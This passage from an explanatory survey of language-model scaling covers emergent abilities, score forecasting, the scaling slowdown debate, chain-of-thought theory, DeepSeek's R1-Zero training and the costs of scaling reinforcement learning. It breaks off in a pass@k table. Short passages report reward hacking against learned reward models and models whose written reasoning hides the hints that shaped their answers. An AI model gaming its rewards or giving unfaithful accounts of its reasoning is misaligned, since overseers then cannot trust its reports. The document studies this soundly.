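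GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, which measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected this was because GPT-3 reads only from left to right, and they suggested training a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design but used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and it beat chance. Making use of distant text had required replacing LSTMs with a new architecture, but on this test a larger model of the same kind was enough.

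The jumps may come from how researchers score the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that a model can improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then shoots up. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 80% of tokens right produces a perfect answer 11% of the time (0.8^10). With 90% of tokens right, it does so 35% of the time, and with 95%, 60% of the time. A model that gets half its tokens right succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test of a few hundred questions. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave credit for partly correct sums, the accuracy of the digits rose steadily with model size, according to Quanta Magazine.

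Wei's team had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they found the loss already falling at model sizes where the score had not changed. They thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get wrong. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 24% while a wrong one stays at 30%, its score doesn't change. Some discontinuities may still be real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism and measures models' internal behaviour on continuous scales instead, but still reports abrupt changes.

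The cause of the jump has limited importance for forecasting. People often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one wrong token may not run, so steady improvement in predicting tokens can still produce a sudden change in usefulness. Wei and colleagues also knew that the loss falls smoothly, but could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. A flat score on a hard test is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit.

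*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) appears to show such a limit. Across two families of open models, accuracy on MMLU's mathematics questions stayed at 19% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while the loss fell by 31%. But Marín ran the tests in January 2024 on models of at most 30 billion parameters, using a sample of 250 questions. In Wei's data, models needed at least 70 billion parameters to do substantially better than chance on MMLU. Marín's models may therefore have been too small to show an improvement, and Marín leaves open whether the result extends to other designs.

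### Predicting benchmark scores from compute

Developers would like to predict a model's scores directly, without first predicting its loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests this by using models trained with less compute to forecast how often a model trained with more compute solves a set of problems. The forecasts were useful when the lower-compute models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, and unreliable below that.

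Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how high models of a given pretraining budget can score after further training. They gathered results for about 7,000 models, mostly open ones, on six benchmarks. For each level of compute they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, and described it with an S-shaped curve:

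score = y₀ + H × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

Here C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the starting level, H is the height of the rise, a and b set its position and steepness, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At 10^24 FLOP, a little under twice Chinchilla's training compute, the estimated ceilings were 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 54% on MATH Level 5 (the hardest problems in a mathematics collection) and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

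Zhang's team fitted the curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the ceiling kept rising, so old curves underestimated new models. However, a flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points on this measure, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve, so compute improved the forecast by a useful but modest amount. The S-curve also has to flatten because no score can exceed 100%, so when scores are near that limit, we can learn little from them about whether the underlying ability has stopped improving.

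Training after pretraining improved mathematics and instruction-following more than knowledge. Base models were already close to the ceiling on a test of knowledge, but far below it in the other two areas. Scaling laws for pretraining therefore omit much of what determines how well a finished model does mathematics.

### From "hitting a wall" to GPT-4.5

When GPT-3 appeared, many people expected its size to bring disappointing returns. In the widely read essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admitted to having expected this too, and took the lack of a slowdown as support for further scaling.

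Marcus made the opposite case in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that Kaplan's laws were observations that might stop holding, and that they measured word prediction rather than comprehension. He also cited research in which larger models had become more fluent but not more trustworthy. He wanted systems that combined neural networks with symbolic rules. DeepMind's Chinchilla results, published later that month, supported him on toxicity but not on truthfulness. Chinchilla produced toxic text about as often as Gopher, but it scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with Gopher's 29.5%, both with no examples in the prompt. A year later GPT-4 reached 86.4% on MMLU. If the wall meant that scores would stop rising, Marcus was wrong about the timing, but his claim about comprehension did not depend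 on those scores.

Predictions of a slowdown returned in November 2024, this time with support from inside the industry. The Information reported that OpenAI employees who had tried Orion, the company's next large model, found that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some thought it was no more reliable than GPT-4 at coding. Sutskever then told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him as saying that the 2010s were "the age of scaling" and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. But he added that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." Altman responded to the reports by posting on social media that there was no wall.

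In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl judged it too early to declare model scaling dead. In his summary of the essay, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) attributed talk of a slowdown to the fact that no large company had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman described it as giant and expensive and warned that it wouldn't lead on benchmarks. According to OpenAI's announcement, it scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, the company's standard model at the time. On a mathematics competition it scored 36.7%, up from GPT-4o's 9.3%, but o3-mini, a far cheaper model trained to reason at length, scored 87.3% on the same competition. GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained it with less compute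 than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first main release in the series to use less than its predecessor.

### Rival explanations for the slowdown

The reports about Orion are compatible with a scaling law that still held. GPT-4 used over sixty times GPT-3's compute, while Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 at about tenfold. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, and compute divided evenly between parameters and data, a sixtyfold step removes about half of the reducible loss and a tenfold step about a third. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger still because GPT-3 had been trained on far too little data for its size. Employees who expected another leap that large were expecting more than the scaling law predicted. Returns might also have fallen below the curve, for instance because good new text was running short, but the reports cannot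 show this because they described people's opinions of the model's answers, not its loss. OpenAI has since published losses from these years, which are a more direct test.

The gap between 2023 and 2025 was partly a pause in scaling. Developers found that customers preferred models that were cheap to run, so they trained smaller ones for longer. Chip clusters big enough for a much larger training run also took time to build. As a result, the public saw few models that could test claims about greater scale.

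Failed training runs are another possibility. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for its next model, that each had run into new problems, and that a six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in computing alone. Faulty hardware, software errors or a poor mix of data can spoil a run, and such failures are weak evidence about the limits of pretraining. But they still add to what a company pays for each step up in scale, whatever the formula predicts.

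The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI found a cheaper way to improve its models. It had shown its first reasoning model two months before the Orion reports, and the mathematics scores of o3-mini and GPT-4.5 help explain the choice. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 had a smaller budget because, for a while, extra reasoning training on a modest base model brought more improvement per dollar than a larger base model. A company could make that choice even if pretraining was still improving at exactly the rate Hoffmann's formula implies. The industry's move away from giant pretraining runs is therefore evidence about relative prices, but it is little evidence of whether the loss had stopped falling.

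### Hooker's essay and the replies to it

The computer scientist Sara Hooker draws a stronger conclusion. After asking whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now regularly beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, from the laboratory Hooker then led, outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Citing Hooker's 2025 paper, Dubach adds in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026) that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not how well a model will perform tasks.

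Hooker's examples compare parameters, but compute also depends on the number of training tokens. BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, or two per parameter, a tenth of Chinchilla's ratio. It was badly undertrained, so a smaller model beating it is weak evidence about scale. Falcon is a better example. It was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion, but Falcon is so much larger that it still used some five times as much compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives Falcon a loss of about 1.93 and the Llama 2.02, so Falcon should have been the better model, all else being equal. Better data and training methods must explain why the Llama beat it. This supports Hooker and agrees with the finding that newer text collections cut the compute small models needed by a factor of twelve.

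Size can still help even when a small new model beats a large old one, because large new models can use the same improvements. To test this, Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that models with 13 billion parameters could attain at the beginning and end of the period their data covers. On the hardest mathematics problems, the estimate rose from 3% to 94%, which leaves larger models little room to do better. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than the mathematics problems do, it rose from 15% to only 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. The statistical effect of size on the attainable score grew over the period on both tests.

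Hooker's argument is therefore much stronger for mathematics than for knowledge. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini differed in the same way. The cheap reasoning model, o3-mini, scored much higher at competition mathematics but answered only about 15% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, a quarter of GPT-4.5's score. A model can work out a proof from a few principles, but it needs to have stored an obscure date to recall it.

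## o1 and DeepSeek-R1: models that write out their reasoning

A long chain of thought helps a model like o3-mini because it lets the model do more consecutive steps of computation than it has layers. In a transformer, each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model with 60 layers can do at most 60 layer steps in a row before it produces its next token. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than that, the model cannot finish it in one pass. But once the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, and the model has another 60 steps to build on it.

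### Following a row of cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps them two at a time. The model reads the list of swaps and has to give the final order.

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |

For each row, a model that writes out this table only has to look up the latest order and the next swap, then exchange two letters. With 1,000 swaps it writes 1,000 rows, and the last row takes about as much work as the first.

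A model that answers immediately has to work out the final order from the list of swaps in a single pass. A longer list doesn't give it more steps, because a transformer processes all positions in parallel, and every path from the first swap to the answer crosses at most 60 layers. An LSTM could apply one swap each time it updated its state. Written reasoning gives the transformer a similar recurrence, with the text serving as the state.

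The network could take a shortcut with the cups by combining neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. In principle, 60 layers are more than enough for that, but the network would have to learn the shortcut in training.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on a general version of the task, in which each move can rearrange all five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one item out of five. With the steps, the models solved it well. The steps also gave the models more information about the task, so Li's team ran a control in which models had to predict the intermediate results but could not read them back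 as input. These models mostly did no better than guessing. The benefit therefore came from feeding the results back in. Written steps also helped greatly in computing the output of a random logic circuit, a problem for which most computer scientists expect no parallel shortcut.

### What the theory proves

Two classes from complexity theory make this precise by describing how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of its input, n.

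TC0 is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³, but the depth, which is the longest path from input to output, may not grow. Such a circuit is like a huge team in which each member does one simple operation per round, and the number of rounds stays the same however long the input is. It can multiply two long numbers or add up a long column of them.

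P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It includes sorting a list, finding the shortest route on a map and solving a system of linear equations.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve, depending on how much it writes before answering.

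| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and only problems that need very little working memory |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof for the last row has two parts. In the first, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each written token records one step of the machine, and attention uses these records to reconstruct what is on the tape. In the second, an ordinary computer simulates the transformer. This takes roughly t² + n² steps if the transformer writes t tokens, so a transformer whose number of written steps grows as a fixed power of n can't solve problems outside P.

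These results assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. The cups problem is out of reach without written steps only if TC0 is smaller than a class called NC1, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. Li and colleagues show that the limit is tighter if the precision is fixed, and the transformer then can't even tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of ones. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a more recent survey, still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.

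The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, which doesn't mean that gradient descent will find them. Before residual connections, training also failed to find a good solution that was available to deep image networks. In the proofs and in Li's experiments, people chose the procedure for the model to follow, whereas a model facing a new problem has to come up with its own steps. The theorems are also about inputs of unlimited length, and the shortcut for the cups shows that a network of fixed depth can do a lot with inputs of realistic size. P also includes computations that would take far more tokens than anyone could pay for, and Merrill and Sabharwal call running a large model for that many steps probably intractable. The theory therefore removes fixed depth as an argument for a permanent limit, but it can't predict how well a trained model will reason.

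### From prompts to training on the model's own reasoning

Researchers first got models to write out chains of thought without extra training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) began the prompt with eight questions and their worked solutions, and the model imitated the format when answering the next question. They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight calculation steps. Google's PaLM models scored as follows.

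| Parameters | Answer only | Written steps first |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The score of 56.9% slightly beat the previous best of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 trained for these problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions. The smallest PaLM wrote fluent but illogical steps, and its score did not improve.

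The table also shows that an apparent plateau can depend on how the models answer. When they answered at once, going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters raised the score by only 13 points, which could easily be mistaken for a missing ability that scale would not supply. The same increase in size raised the score by 53 points when the models wrote out their steps. Scale and written reasoning each raised scores much more when combined with the other.

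Limited depth is unlikely to fully explain this gain, since eight calculations is not many for a network as deep as PaLM. The worked solutions also break a hard question into easy ones that resemble text from pretraining. To find out what mattered, Wei and colleagues tested several variations on LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters. It scored 6.5% when it answered immediately and 14.3% with a chain of thought. When it wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, it scored 6.4%. Dots give the model more positions to compute at, but they carry no intermediate result back to the first layer. When it wrote its reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%, so recalling relevant facts was not enough either.

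Prompting can only draw out reasoning that the model can already produce. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model on its own successful attempts. Their four-stage loop starts with about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers.

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. The software keeps the attempts that reached the correct answer.
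3. For each question the model got wrong, the software shows it the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. If the model now reaches the answer, the software keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers train the original model on everything kept, and the improved model begins the next round.

This raised the GSM8K score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to 10.7%, compared with 3.1% for prompting alone and 5.8% for training on the answers without reasoning. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, the model reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a GPT-3 model that was thirty times larger and trained to answer directly.

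The loop works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2 solved too few to get started, even in simple arithmetic. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses is right half the time, so the software keeps a lot of bad reasoning. Zelikman's team pointed out that their filter approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.

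OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to chains of thought on a much larger scale to train o1, its first reasoning model, and released a preview in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, placed among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME, a mathematics competition, and answered a set of science questions more accurately than people with PhDs. OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, so outsiders could not tell how much of the result depended on undisclosed methods.

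### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek published a training method four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, and R1-Zero, the simpler one, shows the method best. DeepSeek started with the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and gave it no examples of human reasoning. DeepSeek trained it with the algorithm group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each training step went as follows.

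1. For each of 32 questions, the model writes 16 answers. A short instruction tells it to put its reasoning between two markers and then state its answer.
2. A program checks every answer. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs the model's code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does keeping to the required format.
3. The software compares each answer with the others for the same question. Its advantage is A = (reward − mean) / standard deviation, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group.
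4. The update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much any answer can contribute to one update, and a small penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a recent copy of itself.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. If all eight follow the format, the format reward is the same for each and cancels out, so we can count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. STaR discards failed attempts, whereas GRPO trains the model to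 make them less likely.

If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing about solving that question. The base model therefore has to solve a question at least occasionally to learn from it. If it succeeds 15% of the time, 16 attempts will include at least one success in about 93% of cases, compared with fewer than 0.2% if it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. GPT-2 did not meet this condition, which is why STaR failed with it. The condition is also one reason the method relies on a strong base model, even though it looks independent of pretraining. The next case covers whether such training can add abilities that the base model lacks or only makes existing ones more reliable.

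DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems R1-Zero solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. With a majority vote over 16 attempts per problem, it reached 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. The first preprint, from January 2025, gave the final single-attempt figure as 71.0%, while the revised preprint and the version Nature published that September give 77.9%. The two figures may describe different points in training. According to the later text, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped.

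The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, though nobody told it to write at length. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning strategies developing on their own. That fairly describes the training signal, which rewarded only the result and the format. But the pretraining text includes many examples of people correcting themselves, so the model may have been using a familiar pattern more often instead of developing a new one.

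R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek first trained R1 on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with more training on selected answers. Checking answers was harder outside mathematics and code. For general questions, DeepSeek used neural networks to score answers, but it found that models learn to exploit flaws in such scores, a problem known as reward hacking. For that reason, it didn't use these networks for reasoning tasks, and it used their scores for general questions in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. No program can check the answers in much intellectual work, such as judging a legal strategy or a research plan, and R1-Zero's results provide little evidence about such work.

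### Is this a new architecture?

R1-Zero has the same layers, attention and number of parameters as its base model, and training changed only the parameters' values. Transformers have also generated text one token at a time from the beginning. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, describes o1 as applying chain of thought both in training and when it answers. The advance is therefore a new training method on an unchanged architecture, and calling it a success for architecture uses the word too loosely.

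Developers changed what they reward, from predicting the next token of existing text to reaching a correct answer, so this isn't pure scaling either. They could then scale the new method too. The case best supports the moderate position, which expects scale to succeed with further changes of this kind. It also weakens the common inference that a model's failure at a task shows it needs a new architecture. In 2021 a critic could reasonably have blamed transformers' poor performance on multi-step problems on their fixed depth, but would have been wrong to conclude that only a different network could fix it.

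Writing out reasoning still has a limitation that a change of architecture might remove. Later tokens can draw on the internal vectors of earlier ones, but only layer by layer. The last layer's result can get back to the first layer only through the token the model writes. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, while the last layer's vector holds thousands of numbers. Looped models, a later case, try to pass on more of that information without writing it out.

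By mid-2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft and xAI had adopted the method, alongside OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025). The paper distinguishes a longer chain of reasoning from many separate attempts. Only a longer chain gives the model more consecutive steps, while separate attempts, like R1-Zero's 16 votes, give it more chances to be right. Developers now commonly build reasoning into their main models and make its length adjustable. DeepSeek did this with V4, whose scores on long documents depended heavily on the setting, so an ability that seems to be missing in a model's fastest mode may be present in its slowest.

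### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

On hard problems, the written reasoning must help produce the answer. LaMDA lost its advantage when it wrote the reasoning after the answer, and Li's transformers could not follow the rearrangements without reading their own steps. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct answers to school mathematics problems, they found sound reasoning in all but one or two. But written reasoning can be sound without being how the model reached its answer, and they left open what the model computes internally.

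Experiments with planted clues show that models' written reasoning can leave out what influenced their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models by putting a hint about the answer in the question. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and R1 about 39%. Models could answer most of these questions without long reasoning, so they relied less on the written steps than they would in a long proof. The results are still a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as a full record of how a model reached its answer.

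Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and how it reached its answer. STaR's third stage gives a model the answer, has it write a justification, and then deletes the hint from the training data. R1-Zero's rewards covered only the answer and the format, so a wrong step that led to the right answer received the same reward as a correct one. For R1, DeepSeek also rewarded the reasoning itself for staying in one language and for being harmless. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance. OpenAI took the opposite approach with o1 and did not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users, because it wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation. It then hid the raw text from users, so outsiders can't check how faithful it is.

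## How far reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can be scaled

R1-Zero's scores rose as DeepSeek trained it for longer, and rose again when it was allowed to write longer answers. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, before release, and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for reasoning tokens every time the model answers.

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and one against the compute used for reasoning. In both, the score rises in a roughly straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor. For example, a model that scored 20% with 1 unit of compute, 50% with 10 units and 80% with 100 would produce a straight line on such a graph. The first gain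 of 30 points would take 9 extra units, and the second would take 90.

### Ord's argument about cost

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compares the slopes of OpenAI's two graphs. On the inference graph, 100 times the compute raises the score from about 20% to about 80%. Ord finds a similar slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, though he notes some models level off earlier or climb more slowly. On the reinforcement learning graph, 100 times the compute raises the score only from about 33% to 66%. That slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute.

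He checks this against a later OpenAI graph, in which the score rises from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grows 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. The 10,000 is rounded up. The first graph's slope implies about 4,300 and the second's about 7,400, both still far more than 100.

Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning would match a jump between GPT generations, which he puts at 100 times the pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times the inference compute gives about the same benefit. He reckons reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so the same benefit would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning. This is the weakest number in the argument, since it combines several rough exchange rates and both studies, one of them about board games, predate reasoning models. Ord attributes the poor returns to sparse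 feedback. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while a long chain of thought may receive a single reward at the end. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Developers could accept such poor returns because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If it grows from 1% to 10% of the pretraining compute, the whole training run uses only about 9% more compute. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested for its model Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025 Ord therefore expected perhaps one or two more jumps from scaling reinforcement learning, after which most gains would have to come from longer reasoning. He thinks longer reasoning already explained most of the improvement in the first reasoning models, which could make good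 use of chains of thought about 30 times as long as before. Companies would then pay more for every answer, rather than paying once for a training run and spreading its cost over all answers.

### How quickly answers become cheaper

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning improves results largely through longer outputs, but disputes how long the extra cost lasts. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. The savings come from cheaper hardware, more concise reasoning and distillation,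 in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one's answers.

Epoch AI acknowledges weaknesses in the estimate. Distilled models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and models below a certain size probably cannot handle difficult, varied tasks. An older comparison, in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That comparison is less useful here because a reasoning model can have a lower price per token and still cost more per answer.

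Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord looks at the price of the next improvement and Epoch AI at the price of an existing one a year later. If a new ability needs 100 times the inference compute of an old one, and costs fall five- to tenfold a year, then in two to three years the new ability will cost what the old one costs now. The higher price therefore mainly affects people who want the newest abilities immediately. If costs keep falling at that rate, the extra compute also slows progress towards human-level AI less than Ord's figures alone imply.

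Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that models use more compute partly because they complete larger tasks. If a week's work costs five times as much to run as a day's, the model has not become less efficient. According to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026), total corporate spending on AI was rising even as token prices fell, because usage was surging. This is consistent with both Greenblatt's explanation and Ord's.

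### A curve for reinforcement learning

Ord had to read his slopes off a few published graphs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns directly, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one hour of work by one chip) at Meta. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems aside and regularly measured the share of attempts at these that succeeded. An S-shaped curve fitted the results better than a power law:

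R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R is the success rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, C_mid = 10,000 and B = 1, the curve looks like this.

| GPU-hours | Success rate | Gain from last doubling |
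|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 28.0% | |
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 5.3 points |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 6.7 |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 6.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.0% | 5.3 |
| 80,000 | 55.6% | 3.6 |
| 160,000 | 57.6% | 2.0 |

Near the middle of the curve, each doubling of compute brings roughly the same gain, so a developer who stopped at 20,000 GPU-hours would see a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis. A straight stretch is therefore weak evidence that further doublings will keep bringing the same gain.

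In the largest test, Khatri's team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. This makes reinforcement learning more predictable than it had been, but the forecasts cover two- to threefold increases in compute, whereas Ord's argument covers increases of thousands of times.

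The ceiling applies only to a given model, set of problems and training recipe. In one comparison, it rose from 52% to 61% when the researchers calculated the model's final outputs with greater numerical precision. The programs that wrote the answers and those that updated the model had been computing slightly different probabilities. Without that correction, a developer could have mistaken a rounding problem for a limit of reinforcement learning. Larger batches, a better training objective, longer answers and a larger model also raised the ceiling. Scout, the larger model, passed the small model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Even for a fixed setup, A is an estimate of performance with unlimited compute. The estimates from three repeated runs were within about two percentage points of each other.

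Epoch AI cites this study against Ord because its best recipe improved more than twice as fast as DeepSeek's GRPO. If that held for the largest models, going from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times as much compute instead of 10,000 times. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they can't confirm this, but they show that Ord's slope is not a fixed property of reinforcement learning. However, the fitted ceilings suggest that training the same base model for longer will bring only limited gains.

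In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* reported a much longer run of improvement. The trillion-parameter model began with no examples of reasoning and improved over thousands of training steps, gaining about the same amount each time training was multiplied by the same factor. It finished at 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, too close to the maximum for that test to show much further progress.

This climb is consistent with the S-curve because Microsoft kept changing the conditions. When a run became unstable, or a better base model was ready, the team took about a million successful chains of thought from the old run, trained the new model to imitate them and continued from there. It also raised the maximum answer length in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Khatri's results suggest that better base models and longer answers both raise the ceiling. A company can therefore keep improving its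 models even if every run would level off, but it needs to keep making these two changes.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The need for better base models raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. On a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model might solve the first on 10% of its attempts and the second on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the first on 90% and never solve the second.

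| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 42% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it with 100. To estimate pass@k without too much noise, researchers sample n attempts from the model, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k of them drawn at random include at least one success. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

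In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with images. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
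| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

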